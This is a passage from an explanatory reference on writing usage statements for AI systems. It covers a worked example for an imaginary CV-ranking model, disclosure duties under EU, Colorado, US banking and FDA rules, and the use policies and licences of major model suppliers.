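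A usage statement should separate advice from prohibitions, because a deployer may sometimes have good grounds for departing from advice, as doctors do when they prescribe off-label. Pistilli and colleagues distinguish how people *can* use a technology (a technical question), how they *shall* use it (a legal one) and how they *ought* to use it (an ethical one). If a statement is just a long list of items beginning "do not", the reader can't tell whether the supplier meant each one as a technical, legal or ethical limit.

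The wording matters as much as the headings. "The model may produce inaccurate output" is true of every model, so it gives a deployer nothing to act on. Chae and colleagues criticise a similar line, "may generate harmful content", when it appears without the tests or the conditions under which the model failed. Here is a better line for the imaginary CV model:

> In two-column CVs, the model misread years of experience in 9% of cases (54 of 600). Check the dates by hand.

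This line includes a specific input, a measured failure rate and an instruction for the user. If 150 of a recruiter's 600 applications have two columns, about 14 of those will probably contain this mistake, and the recruiter knows to check all 150.

The supplier has to test 600 CVs to write that line. A supplier that has not done so could still write "We have not tested two-column CVs", which is much more useful than the line about inaccurate output.

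### A worked example

The left-hand column below is a complete usage statement of about 200 words for the CV model. All the figures are invented. The right-hand column gives the misuse each line should prevent.

| Usage statement | Misuse it should prevent |
|---|---|
| This model ranks CVs to suggest the order in which a recruiter reads them. It does not predict how well anyone will do the job. | A manager uses the scores to set starting salaries. |
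| Only recruiters who have taken our half-day course should use it. | A manager who has never recruited anyone runs it alone. |
| We tested it on 5,000 applicants for office jobs at British firms. | The Warsaw hospital ranks nurses with it. |
| Use English CVs of up to four pages, in text form. | Someone uploads Polish CVs or photographs of paper ones. |
| Read every CV before you reject the applicant. | A busy recruiter reads the top twenty and rejects the rest. |
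| The software marks scores of 60 or more "read first". In our tests, 18% of the applicants whom recruiters chose to interview scored below 60. | A firm treats 60 as the pass mark. |
| In two-column CVs, the model misread years of experience in 9% of cases (54 of 600). Check the dates by hand. | A recruiter trusts a low score that results from reading twelve years as two. |
| We advise against using scores for people leaving the armed forces, because our tests included only 11. | A recruiter takes a former soldier's low score as seriously as anyone else's. |
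| Your contract forbids automatic rejection and any attempt to estimate age, health or ethnicity. | A firm sends automatic refusals, or screens out everyone over fifty. |
| These figures may no longer apply if you change the cut-off, retrain the model or recruit for another kind of job. | A firm relies on the old test results after altering the product. |
| Version 2.3, tested in March 2026. We will review this statement in March 2027. | A personnel office follows a statement for a version it no longer runs. |
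| Report mistakes to our testing team, on the number shown on the login page. | Staff work around a fault, and other customers keep running into it. |

The 18% is the best reason in the statement to read every CV. If 50 of the 600 applicants deserve an interview, about nine of them will score below 60. The supplier's sales staff would probably prefer to leave this figure out.

The line about former soldiers is there because of a gap in the tests, and the supplier could replace it with a measured error rate by testing more former soldiers. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest testing a model meant for a workplace where people are much alike both on a group that matches the workplace and on people who may be harder for the model, such as those from outside that population.

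The statement leaves out the training method, the full test results and the earlier models this one was built from. An engineer would want all of these, and the supplier can put them in a longer model card. Someone in a hurry may not read even 200 words, so next to the button that rejects an applicant, the software should repeat the instruction to read every CV.

### Models with no single use

Nobody could write this statement for a general-purpose chatbot, because its supplier doesn't know whether the next user will draft a wedding speech or ask about chest pain. But Smith and colleagues warn that without a statement, someone may move the model to a setting it doesn't suit.

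A usage statement can list the forbidden uses. BLOOM's licence has 13 restrictions, including bans on giving medical advice and on publishing generated text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. A list like this is fairly short, and it applies to every product that anyone builds on the model. However, readers may assume that everything else is allowed. BLOOM's model card puts scoring job applicants out of scope, but the licence does not forbid it by name. The licence bans discrimination and certain fully automated decisions, so an employer who read only the licence could easily conclude that scoring applicants was acceptable as long as a person made the final choice.

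A supplier could instead set conditions according to risk. It might require nothing for a party invitation, a human check for a summary of a nurse's CV, and independent testing for any diagnosis. These rules would cover uses nobody foresaw. But the deployer would have to judge the risk, and would have an incentive to call it low.

Chae and colleagues suggest stricter disclosure and licensing for more capable models, perhaps based on training compute, benchmark results or the scale of deployment. Outsiders can check some of these figures more easily than a deployer's intentions. But they are a poor guide to safe use, since a small, weak model can do serious harm if a clinic uses it to calculate doses.

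The supplier can also let whoever builds the product define the scope, as with the football application. The builder knows the users, the data and the purpose, and so can write a specific statement, but may know little about how the supplier trained the underlying model. Some licences are meant to keep both kinds of information together. Pistilli and colleagues describe one from BigCode, a project that makes models for writing software. It requires anyone who shares a modified model to publish a card at least as good as the original and document the changes.

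These answers work best in combination. The supplier of the general model can best forbid uses, report its tests and say which models it was derived from, and the builder can then write the statement for the product. People who use a general chatbot directly have no builder to write one for them. For them, a simple rule based on risk is probably the most useful, such as having a qualified person check anything that affects someone's health, job or money.

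### Can a language model write the statement?

Writing good documentation takes time, and developers often neglect it. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tested whether language models could write some of it in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*. They chose 48 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, all with model cards of at least 1,000 words, so the cards they studied were better than average.

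They first gave existing cards to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and told it to rearrange the contents under standard headings and add nothing. It kept about 94% of the individual facts for the median card, but only 48% for the worst. The content it dropped most often included practical advice, such as a tip to insert commas where a speech generator should pause.

It also invented intended users in 15 of the 48 cards. It typically gave a list such as "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators" when the original named only some of these groups or none. Toma and colleagues consider most of the invented content vague and easy to correct. Such content could do more damage in a usage statement, because a teacher who saw "educators" might reasonably think somebody had tested the model for schools.

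In a harder task, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new cards from the models' files and research papers after the original cards were removed. Of the 48 drafts, 26 had no errors, and the others had one to three incorrect sections each. Most errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size.

Language models also marked the drafts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was itself one of the two main markers, a third model settled disagreements, and the researchers did not check by hand that the errors were real. "No errors" also means only that a draft agreed with the files, so a draft that left out two-column layouts would get full marks if the CV company had never tested them.

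The drafts filled some gaps in the original cards. The number of models without a stated decision threshold fell from 45 to 33 out of 48, and the number without stated out-of-scope uses fell from 19 to 16. Much of the added information evidently came from the research papers. When the researchers withheld the papers for the 26 models that had one, Gemini left the out-of-scope field empty for 19 of them. It could report limits that the developers had written down somewhere, but otherwise it had little information to use.

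Both Gemini models are old, and current ones would probably make fewer copying mistakes. A capable model with access to the CV software and suitable test data could also run some of the missing tests. But it can't find out from the files what the supplier intended if nobody recorded it, which uses the contract will forbid, or what recruiters do with the scores. Somebody at the company also has to decide which uses the company is willing to support.

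It would be sensible to let a language model draft the factual fields and mark the ones it can't fill. Toma and colleagues told Gemini to write "Insufficient information" in those fields. These entries may be the most useful part of the draft for a supplier, because they show its staff what they still have to test or decide.

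## What the law requires suppliers to tell users

Some suppliers will soon have to write a usage statement. A Colorado law requires one for CV-screening software from January 2027, and an EU law does so from December 2027. Neither law requires one for a program that recommends films. American banks and makers of medical devices follow older rules, which divide the work between supplier and user differently.

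### The EU's instructions for use

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems for listed uses in areas such as hiring, education and policing, and others are built into products that EU safety law already covers.

Sales material counts towards a system's intended purpose, so the CV company can't narrow that purpose to office jobs just by editing its instructions if it still offers help with "any role" on its website.

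*Article 13* lists what the instructions must contain. In the European Commission's *Article 13*, a consolidated text from July 2026, the main items are:

- the intended purpose and the provider's contact details
- the accuracy to expect, how the provider measured it, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it
- known or foreseeable circumstances that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, in intended use or in reasonably foreseeable misuse
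- "when appropriate", the system's performance for particular groups and the input it needs
- how to interpret the output, where applicable, and how people should oversee the system
- the system's expected lifetime, its maintenance and any changes already planned

These items cover most of the 200-word statement for the CV model. The item on misuse requires suppliers to disclose more than many would choose to. The CV company can foresee that a busy recruiter will reject applicants without reading their CVs, so it must explain that risk even though it never intended the model to be used that way.

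The item about groups is weaker because it covers only people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. A provider that declares a narrower purpose therefore has fewer groups to report on. The Warsaw hospital would learn that the model is for British office jobs, but not how badly it ranks nurses.

The article doesn't list discouraged uses as a separate item, but Recital 72, part of the Act's introductory explanation, recommends that the instructions include examples of "intended and precluded uses" where appropriate. According to the recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its website, the instructions are meant to help deployers understand a system's strengths and limitations and meet their own legal duties.

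Under Article 26, deployers' main duty is to take appropriate measures to use a high-risk system according to its instructions. They must also assign human oversight to competent people and make sure any input they control suits the system's intended purpose. If they have reason to think following the instructions could still create a serious enough risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

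This gives the supplier's wording a lot of power. In the worked example, the CV company only advised against using scores for people leaving the armed forces, and left the recruiter some discretion. Once the same sentence is in the instructions for use, a cautious employer will probably treat it as a prohibition. A supplier that fills its instructions with defensive warnings could make its product hard to use lawfully.

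None of these duties applies yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to systems embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Article 111 largely exempts systems already on the market by those dates, unless their design changes significantly. Some CV software that firms use today may therefore never come with these instructions.

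### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer that changes a system's purpose can become responsible for the provider's duties, including writing the instructions. Under Article 25, this happens if the system was not high-risk before and the new purpose makes it so. The standard example is an employer who uses a general assistant to screen CVs. Anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one also takes on the provider's duties under this article.

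The Warsaw hospital is a harder case. The CV model was high-risk from the start, so it didn't become high-risk when the hospital used it on nurses instead of office workers. The hospital would become the provider only if its new use counted as a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change *to the system*. Uploading different CVs to unchanged software may not qualify. The hospital would still have broken the instructions, but it probably wouldn't have to test the model on nurses and write new instructions.

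When a deployer takes over as provider, the original supplier normally has to cooperate and give it the information it needs. The supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a ban therefore takes on a provider's duties without the original supplier's files.

### What makers of general-purpose models must pass on

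Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to supply documentation to the companies that build products on it. The documentation must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limits. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it.

The minimum contents are in Annex XII, which EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace-safety agency, lists as documentation for "downstream providers". They include the tasks the model is intended to perform, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the licence, the formats of input and output, and information about the training data. (A later part of this reference covers the policies and licences themselves.)

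The annex doesn't list error rates or failed tests. A builder could argue that nobody can understand a model's limits without them, but a provider could supply everything the annex lists and still leave them out. Providers of free and open-source models are mostly exempt, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Ordinary chatbot users have no right to any of this documentation.

### Colorado's two laws

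The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required developers of high-risk AI to describe its "reasonably foreseeable uses and known harmful or inappropriate uses", but it never took effect. The start date moved from February to June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*, and on 14 May the governor signed a replacement.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care or public benefits. From 1 January 2027, a developer must give each deployer a general statement of the tool's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses. The developer must also describe the training data, the tool's known limits and when not to use it, and give instructions for use, monitoring and human review. If an update changes the intended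 use or the limits, the developer must tell deployers within a reasonable time.

The new act replaces "reasonably foreseeable uses" with "intended uses". Both acts require suppliers to disclose uses they already know are harmful, so the change mainly affects uses that a supplier could have predicted but never looked into. Under the 2026 wording, a company has less to disclose if it avoids finding out what its customers do.

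The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would make the statement somewhat more specific by requiring developers to name the types of decision for which a tool is intended and those for which it is not. A bank would then know not to use the CV model on loan applicants. But "hiring" probably counts as a type of decision, so the draft might not require the company to say which jobs it had tested the model for.

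The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and said the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this promise is not binding and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

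Deployers in Colorado have no express duty to follow the supplier's instructions. They must tell people that they use the tool, explain a bad outcome within thirty days, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the tool's intended use and material limits. The usage statement should therefore reach at least one person who can overturn a decision, although only after a rejected applicant asks for a review.

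On 9 April 2026, xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued to stop the 2024 act on six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and a court paused the law later that month. The suit challenged the duty to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination", a duty that the 2026 act does not contain.

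Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that the case might delay the replacement law. But Zweifel-Keegan's 20 November column, *A view from DC* (2026), still gives 1 January as the start date.

### Guidance for American banks

Bank regulators leave most of the work to the user. The Federal Reserve issued its revised guidance on 17 April 2026 as SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued the same text as Bulletin 2026-13.

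The new version of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk, but it does not tell banks to stop. A bank that extends a model to a new use should consider analysing that use and its limits, and review whether its existing controls are good enough.

This approach is more flexible than the EU's. Suppose a bank has a model that predicts which homeowners will fall behind on their mortgages, and wants to use it for car loans. Its analysts can test the model on past car loans and record the results. The bank doesn't need the supplier's approval because it has the staff and data to replace the missing evidence, while the Warsaw hospital has neither.

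The 2011 guidance called for banks to require evidence of a vendor product's design and intended use, and for vendors to indicate clearly its limits and where using it might be problematic. In the 2026 version, the agencies recommend that a bank understand the vendor's model and check that it remains fit for purpose, but they no longer set out what the vendor should disclose. A large bank can insist on disclosure in the contract, but a smaller one has lost wording it could quote in negotiations. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets in any case.

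The guidance is not binding. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI and "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision, but it still covers other kinds of machine learning.

### Medical devices and off-label software

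Of the regulators covered here, the FDA in the United States examines a supplier's statement of intended use most closely. A manufacturer of diagnostic software must state what the software is for, and for all but the lowest-risk devices it usually has to submit evidence before selling it. Most devices that need review go through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its product has the same intended use as one already on sale and is substantially equivalent to it. A major change to that use requires a new submission.

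The label must give adequate directions for use. For a prescription device, this means the information a licensed practitioner needs to use it safely for its intended purpose, including hazards and contraindications (conditions under which nobody should use it). If the required information is missing, the device is legally "misbranded" and the manufacturer may not sell it.

As with drugs, federal law lets a practitioner use a legally marketed device for any condition within a genuine doctor–patient relationship. For example, if the FDA has cleared software to find bleeding on brain scans of adults, a doctor may run it on a child's scan, but the manufacturer may not promote it for children without going back to the FDA.

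Off-label use of software can spread faster than off-label prescribing. A doctor who prescribes a drug off-label usually decides for one patient at a time. A hospital's IT department could connect the bleeding detector to every brain scanner in the building, including the one in the children's ward, without any doctor making a decision. But software, unlike a pill, can check the patient's age. Scan files normally record the date of birth, so the manufacturer could make the detector reject scans of children or display a warning beside the result.

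Colorado's act leaves FDA-regulated devices to the FDA. Software built into a hospital's electronic records system can fall under a separate federal certification rule with its own requirements for usage information.

### Who writes, who follows and what happens if guidance is missing

| Regime | Who must write | Who must follow | If guidance is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | The provider | The deployer | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; importers and distributors must not pass the system on |
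| EU, general-purpose models | The model's provider | Nobody, under Article 53 | Fines of up to the same amounts |
| Colorado | The developer | Nobody directly | The attorney general can sue, usually after giving the developer 60 days to fix the problem |
| US banks | The bank, for its own models | The bank, as good practice | No penalty for that alone |
| US medical devices | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, in its promotion; doctors may depart from it | The manufacturer may not sell the device |

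The EU has the strictest rules for deployers. The FDA has the strongest check on suppliers because it can read their usage statements before a product goes on sale. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including CV software, assess their own compliance, so an authority may not see the instructions until something has gone wrong.

Colorado will probably do little to enforce its law. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. The period for fixing violations does not apply to developers who break the law knowingly or repeatedly, and the provision that created it expires in 2030. An applicant rejected by a badly documented tool can't sue over the missing statement but can still sue for discrimination under older laws.

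### Does the law reward narrow wording?

Critics of intended-use rules can argue that a supplier responsible only for the uses it declares has an incentive to declare as few as possible and leave customers to pursue other uses at their own risk.

Colorado's act comes closest to creating this incentive. In a discrimination case, a developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the tool in a way the developer had "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, the thinking behind an earlier draft was that developers should be responsible for harm when customers use a tool as designed, and deployers when they modify it or use it in a way the developer didn't intend.

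Suppose the CV company declares its model suitable only for office jobs. A warehouse in Denver uses it to rank forklift drivers, the model ranks older applicants near the bottom, and those applicants sue. If the company never offered the model for warehouse work, only the warehouse can be liable under this rule.

But a narrow statement can help the company only so much, because the verbs in the list are joined by "or" and the applicants need to prove only one of them. A web page about warehouse hiring would be enough, and a "warehouse" setting in the software's menu might be too. The rule therefore works quite well against suppliers whose products or advertisements contradict their own guidance. It works less well when a salesperson recommends the forbidden use in a meeting and nobody writes it down.

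A supplier that knows about the use and says nothing is harder to hold liable. The CV company may see from its records that a third of its customers hire warehouse staff, and still renew their subscriptions every year. The act does not make this knowledge a separate ground for liability. If the company knows the use is inappropriate, it has to list it, but it can then keep selling to those customers. A court might decide that a company that keeps renewing those contracts intends the use, but no court has ruled on this because the act isn't in force.

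A developer that fails to write the required statement also keeps this protection, but it loses an exception to the act's rule on contracts. The act cancels clauses that shift the cost of a company's own discriminatory acts or omissions onto the other party. The exception covers developers whose tool a customer used in an unintended way, but only if they have met their documentation duties. A supplier therefore has a financial reason to write the statement, although its lawyer will want it to be narrow.

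The 2024 act would not have removed the incentive. It would have required suppliers to document foreseeable uses, but their duty of care would have covered only risks from "intended and contracted uses", according to the legal blog Byte Back.

Suppliers benefit most clearly from narrow wording under Colorado's exemption for chatbots. The state's 2024 act exempted a chatbot if its use policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. The 2026 act exempts one if the policy prohibits using its output in a consequential decision and nobody markets, configures or intends it for one. A supplier can meet its part of this test by adding one sentence to its policy and not advertising the chatbot for such decisions. An employer that sets up the chatbot to score applicants probably loses the exemption, because the employer then intends that use. But the supplier still owes the employer no usage statement,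 since the documentation duties apply only to tools sold, configured or licensed for such decisions.

Under EU law, suppliers gain less by stating a narrow purpose. A provider of a high-risk system must deal with reasonably foreseeable misuse even if it states the purpose narrowly, and its sales material helps define that purpose. But a provider can avoid the high-risk rules altogether by declaring a harmless purpose and keeping to it. If it explicitly bans high-risk uses, it also doesn't have to help a customer who ignores the ban.

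American device law has the best remedy for labels that omit a likely and potentially harmful use. If the FDA finds it reasonably likely that people will use a device in a way its proposed label doesn't mention, and that this could cause harm, it can require a statement about that use on the label before clearing the device under 510(k). The agency can also consider a company's advertising and product design when deciding what use the company intends. Knowledge of off-label use doesn't establish intent by itself, so a company doesn't break the rule just by knowing that doctors use its product off-label on children.

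Narrow wording can help users. "Office jobs only" accurately describes what the CV company tested, and it would have stopped a careful manager at the warehouse from using the tool. Making the supplier liable for every foreseeable use would give it a reason to block bad uses, but also a reason to refuse small customers it can't monitor. A warehouse operator that learns it would carry all the liability may demand a wider statement, with tests to support it, or buy from another supplier. Large employers can do this more easily than small ones.

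The incentive is most harmful when a supplier earns money from a use it has disclaimed. Colorado could reduce the problem by protecting developers only if they have written the required statement and have not knowingly kept selling for uses the statement doesn't cover.

It is not yet known whether suppliers will narrow their statements. From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many enforcement actions the office has filed and how many developers and deployers it gave time to fix a violation. Those figures won't cover the wording of the statements, so someone will have to collect the statements and compare them with the promises on sales pages to find out.

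## Use policies and licences for general-purpose models

The maker of a general-purpose model can't write a usage statement like the one for the CV model, but it can forbid some uses and set conditions for others. A company that runs the model on its own computers usually does this in an acceptable use policy, which customers accept along with its other terms. A company that publishes the model for anyone to download must rely mainly on the licence, and the most common licences for such models don't restrict use.

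### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who sends input to its Claude models, including people who use another company's product built on them. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026.

Anthropic's usage policy begins with prohibitions for all users, under 15 headings. Many concern serious crimes, such as making malware or child abuse material. Others cover things that are often legal, such as using Claude to write sexually explicit stories, or to suggest whom the police should arrest or which prisoners should get early release. A parole board therefore can't use Claude to score prisoners, even if its members read every file themselves.

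Anthropic also sets requirements for high-risk uses, listing 11 areas in which a recommendation could seriously affect somebody, including employment, housing, credit and insurance. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it or passes it on as advice. Whoever uses the model must also tell the person concerned that AI helped to produce the recommendation. If the Warsaw hospital used Claude to rank nurses' CVs, somebody who knows how to recruit nurses would have to check the ranking before the hospital rejected anyone, and the hospital would have to tell the applicants that it had used AI.

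The last part contains guidelines for particular products. A chatbot that talks to the public must disclose that it is an AI, at least at the start of each session. Products for children must follow extra rules. Anyone who builds an agentic system on Claude is responsible for what that system does.

All these rules govern the customer's conduct. They permit the hospital to rank nurses but give no information on how often Claude ranks nurses badly, so the hospital would still need test results from somewhere else. Anthropic adds only that its products may not suit every use.

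According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company revises the policy every year, and most of the latest changes clarify existing rules. One new section brings together the bans on fake accounts and fabricated news sites, after state media and commercial firms used Claude to run networks of them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that some rules were loosened. Journalism is no longer on the high-risk list, and political campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting.

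### What a law firm or a clinic must do

A law firm may use Claude to advise a client on a specific dispute, or to prepare a document for the client to sign, if a qualified person reviews the output and the firm tells the client that it used AI. The firm doesn't have to name Claude. The reviewer must have training or experience in the field, and a licence if the law requires one for that work, and remains responsible for the advice.

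Internal work is exempt. A solicitor can ask Claude to summarise forty judgments and then write the advice herself without telling the client she used it. General information is exempt too, so a housing charity's chatbot may explain what the law says about eviction. But if a tenant asks what to do about a letter from her landlord, a qualified person has to check the answer before she sees it, which in practice rules out a fully automatic legal adviser.

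In medicine, the conditions apply to diagnosing a patient, starting, stopping or adjusting a treatment, and interpreting a patient's symptoms or test results. A clinic's chatbot may explain a diagnosis that the doctor has already given. If Claude suggests a new dose, a qualified clinician must review it first, and the patient must be told that AI was involved. Where the law allows, a health insurer can skip the human review when it approves care that a clinician has ordered, but not when it refuses that care.

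Anthropic added separate rules for machines. For example, if Claude adjusts an infusion pump without anyone approving each change, a qualified person must be able to watch the pump and stop it at any time. The pump must go into a safe state if it loses its connection to Claude, and either the pump or a controller that doesn't depend on Claude must enforce the maximum dose.

The exemption for internal work leaves a gap. If Claude summarises a patient's notes and omits an allergy to penicillin, these requirements don't oblige the doctor to check the summary against the notes. She may then prescribe penicillin without knowing about the allergy. The requirements also seem aimed at people who advise others or make decisions about them, so they probably give little protection to someone who asks Claude about her own chest pain at home.

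### How OpenAI's rules differ

The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. It includes the conditions for high-risk uses in its list of prohibitions rather than in a separate section.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal legal or medical advice | A qualified person reviews it before the client or patient gets it | Tools that give advice requiring a licence need "appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional |
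| Decisions about jobs, housing or credit | A qualified person reviews the recommendation first | No automation of high-stakes actions without human review |
| Telling the person affected | Required | Not in the policy |
| Police work | No suggesting decisions such as arrests; legal research allowed | Only with OpenAI's approval |
| Political campaigning | Allowed if it isn't deceptive | Forbidden |

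"Appropriate involvement" is much vaguer than Anthropic's rule. A clinic could argue that a doctor who approved its chatbot's design in January was appropriately involved in an answer the chatbot gave in June, whereas Anthropic's policy would require someone to read that answer.

OpenAI's earlier wording was broader in one respect. As quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, it forbade the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional involved, which could have covered a person asking about his own rash. The new wording is about people who build or offer tools for others.

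According to its changelog, OpenAI required developers to get advance approval for their applications until October 2022 and to register them until November of that year, when it switched to monitoring for violations. It still requires prior approval for national security and police work, and it can grant other partners exceptions case by case.

Policies used to vary far more than these two do. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and found 127 distinct kinds of forbidden use. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six. Only eight of the 30 restricted medical advice. The counts are out of date, but a cloud service that offers models from many suppliers still has the problem Klyman described of having to enforce a different list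 for each one.

### When anyone can download the model

A supplier that hosts its model can refuse to serve a customer. Once it has published the weights (the trained parameters), anyone can run the model on their own computer, and the supplier can set conditions only in the documents that come with them.

Some suppliers release models, such as BLOOM, under a responsible-AI licence (RAIL), which lets people copy and modify the model but forbids certain uses. Pistilli and colleagues trace these licences to AI developers' concern about potential misuse.

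Meta releases its Llama models under its own licence, which includes an acceptable use policy. Llama 2 users also had to indemnify Meta, which means covering its costs if a third party made a claim over their use of the model. Google instead published the prohibited uses for its Gemma models in a separate policy, which the model cards mention. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the April 2026 release of the next generation under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

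Terms can differ even between models from the same company, so a developer can't assume that one model's terms apply to another. According to Chae and colleagues, DeepSeek attaches use restrictions to its main models. Its "distilled" models, which are smaller and trained on a larger model's output, are covered by both the permissive MIT licence and the terms of whichever model DeepSeek started from.

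Apache 2.0 and MIT are licences for ordinary software that let people use, change and share the work for any purpose if they meet a few conditions, such as keeping the copyright notice. Chae and colleagues concede that Apache 2.0 doesn't expressly prohibit limits on use. But they argue that the rights it grants are so broad, and its list of conditions so complete, that a supplier cannot add such limits.

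### Why a policy may not bind anyone

Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0. It has also published a usage policy on its website, but neither the model cards nor the licence terms mention it. If a developer downloads a Qwen model from Hugging Face and builds something the policy forbids, the policy may not bind them. Chae and colleagues give four reasons why policies like this often fail to bind.

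A use policy may not bind a developer who never agreed to it. An open-source licence is a permission granted by one side, so it can take effect without the user's agreement. A policy that takes away some of that permission generally needs the user's agreement, or something the law treats as equivalent.

She also had no notice of the policy, which wasn't linked. US courts are generally sceptical of terms that a website only links to if users had no good reason to know about them. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) makes a similar point about licences on Hugging Face and GitHub, which often appear as a small icon or one link among many.

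If she did find the policy, it would conflict with the licence. Apache 2.0 permits any use, and she could reasonably rely on that permission.

Finally, Alibaba has no practical way to find out. The model runs on her own computer and sends nothing back.

The first three reasons are weaker for other suppliers. Henderson and Lemley (2024) report in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that most US courts will enforce a website's terms if the link to them is conspicuous. At the time, people had to accept the terms before they could open a Claude account or download Llama from its official source. But other people regularly upload copies of open-weight models with the terms altered or missing, and someone who downloads such a copy may not have agreed to any terms.

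The licences themselves may be hard to enforce. A copyright licence permits what copyright would otherwise forbid, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects model weights, because a court could regard them as purely functional. Without copyright, nobody would need the supplier's permission to copy the weights, and breaking the licence would not be infringement. The supplier could try to sue for breach of contract, but a contract binds only people who agreed to it, and some American courts won't enforce one that forbids copying something copyright law doesn't protect. This matters less to Anthropic and OpenAI when they host a model, because they can close an account without going to court.

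Chae and colleagues propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for AI models. Their version would attach the use policy, cover a model's output and extend to rights other than copyright. They would also have download sites make people acknowledge a model's safety information before downloading it. Together these changes would deal with assent, notice and the conflict, at least for people who download from the official page, but Alibaba still couldn't see what the developer in Lyon was doing.

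### Should suppliers set the limits?

Klyman objects that AI companies alone decide what counts as acceptable. Large customers may be able to negotiate the terms, but individuals have to accept them. Klyman thinks companies choose their restrictions largely to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks. More of the 30 policies explicitly prohibited misinformation (26) than child abuse material (21). This gives only limited support to Klyman's view, because all 30 prohibited illegal content in general, which would include child abuse material.

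Some restrictions protect the supplier's business. OpenAI now has a long section forbidding customers from using its models' output to train competing models, and Anthropic forbids training on Claude's output without permission. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competition to be even harder to enforce in court than rules about responsible use.

Policies also move responsibility from the company to its users, who may not be able to bear it. Klyman gives the example of someone who turns to a chatbot while thinking about self-harm. It makes little sense to hold that person responsible for keeping the model's answers within the rules.

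Broad bans can also block useful work. Meta's policy for Llama 2 banned operating "heavy machinery" where there was a risk of injury but didn't define the term, so a robotics company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into commands might have broken the policy. Bans on content about illegal drugs can hinder charities that help people with addictions. Klyman also worried about researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour, because a company may close their accounts for breaking its rules. OpenAI allows benchmarking but prohibits "unsolicited safety testing".

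Klyman concedes that a policy can do some good even if nobody enforces it. Most users don't want to produce forbidden content, and companies are likely to comply because their lawyers worry about the consequences of a violation.

Henderson and Lemley would leave limits on the use of models to legislation rather than to companies. Elected lawmakers have more legitimacy than a company's policy staff, but not every government is elected, and official limits can be worse than a company's. For example, Chinese guidance from 2024 includes subverting state power among the 31 risks that developers must guard against.

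Governments may also want fewer limits than the supplier does. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an entry in a tracker of company policies. People who oppose such uses may be glad that a private company could refuse. But Anthropic reserves the right to adjust its restrictions for some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, which is the kind of unilateral decision Klyman objects to.

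Chae and colleagues draw a reasonable test from this debate: a restriction should be clear, predictable and proportionate, and society should broadly agree that the use is wrong. A ban on child abuse material easily meets this test, but Meta's restriction on heavy machinery fails it because it is unclear.

### The open-source objection

Many open-source developers reject all limits on use. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, doesn't accept licences that restrict use in any field. Even a sensible ban on medical use therefore prevents a licence from being open source.

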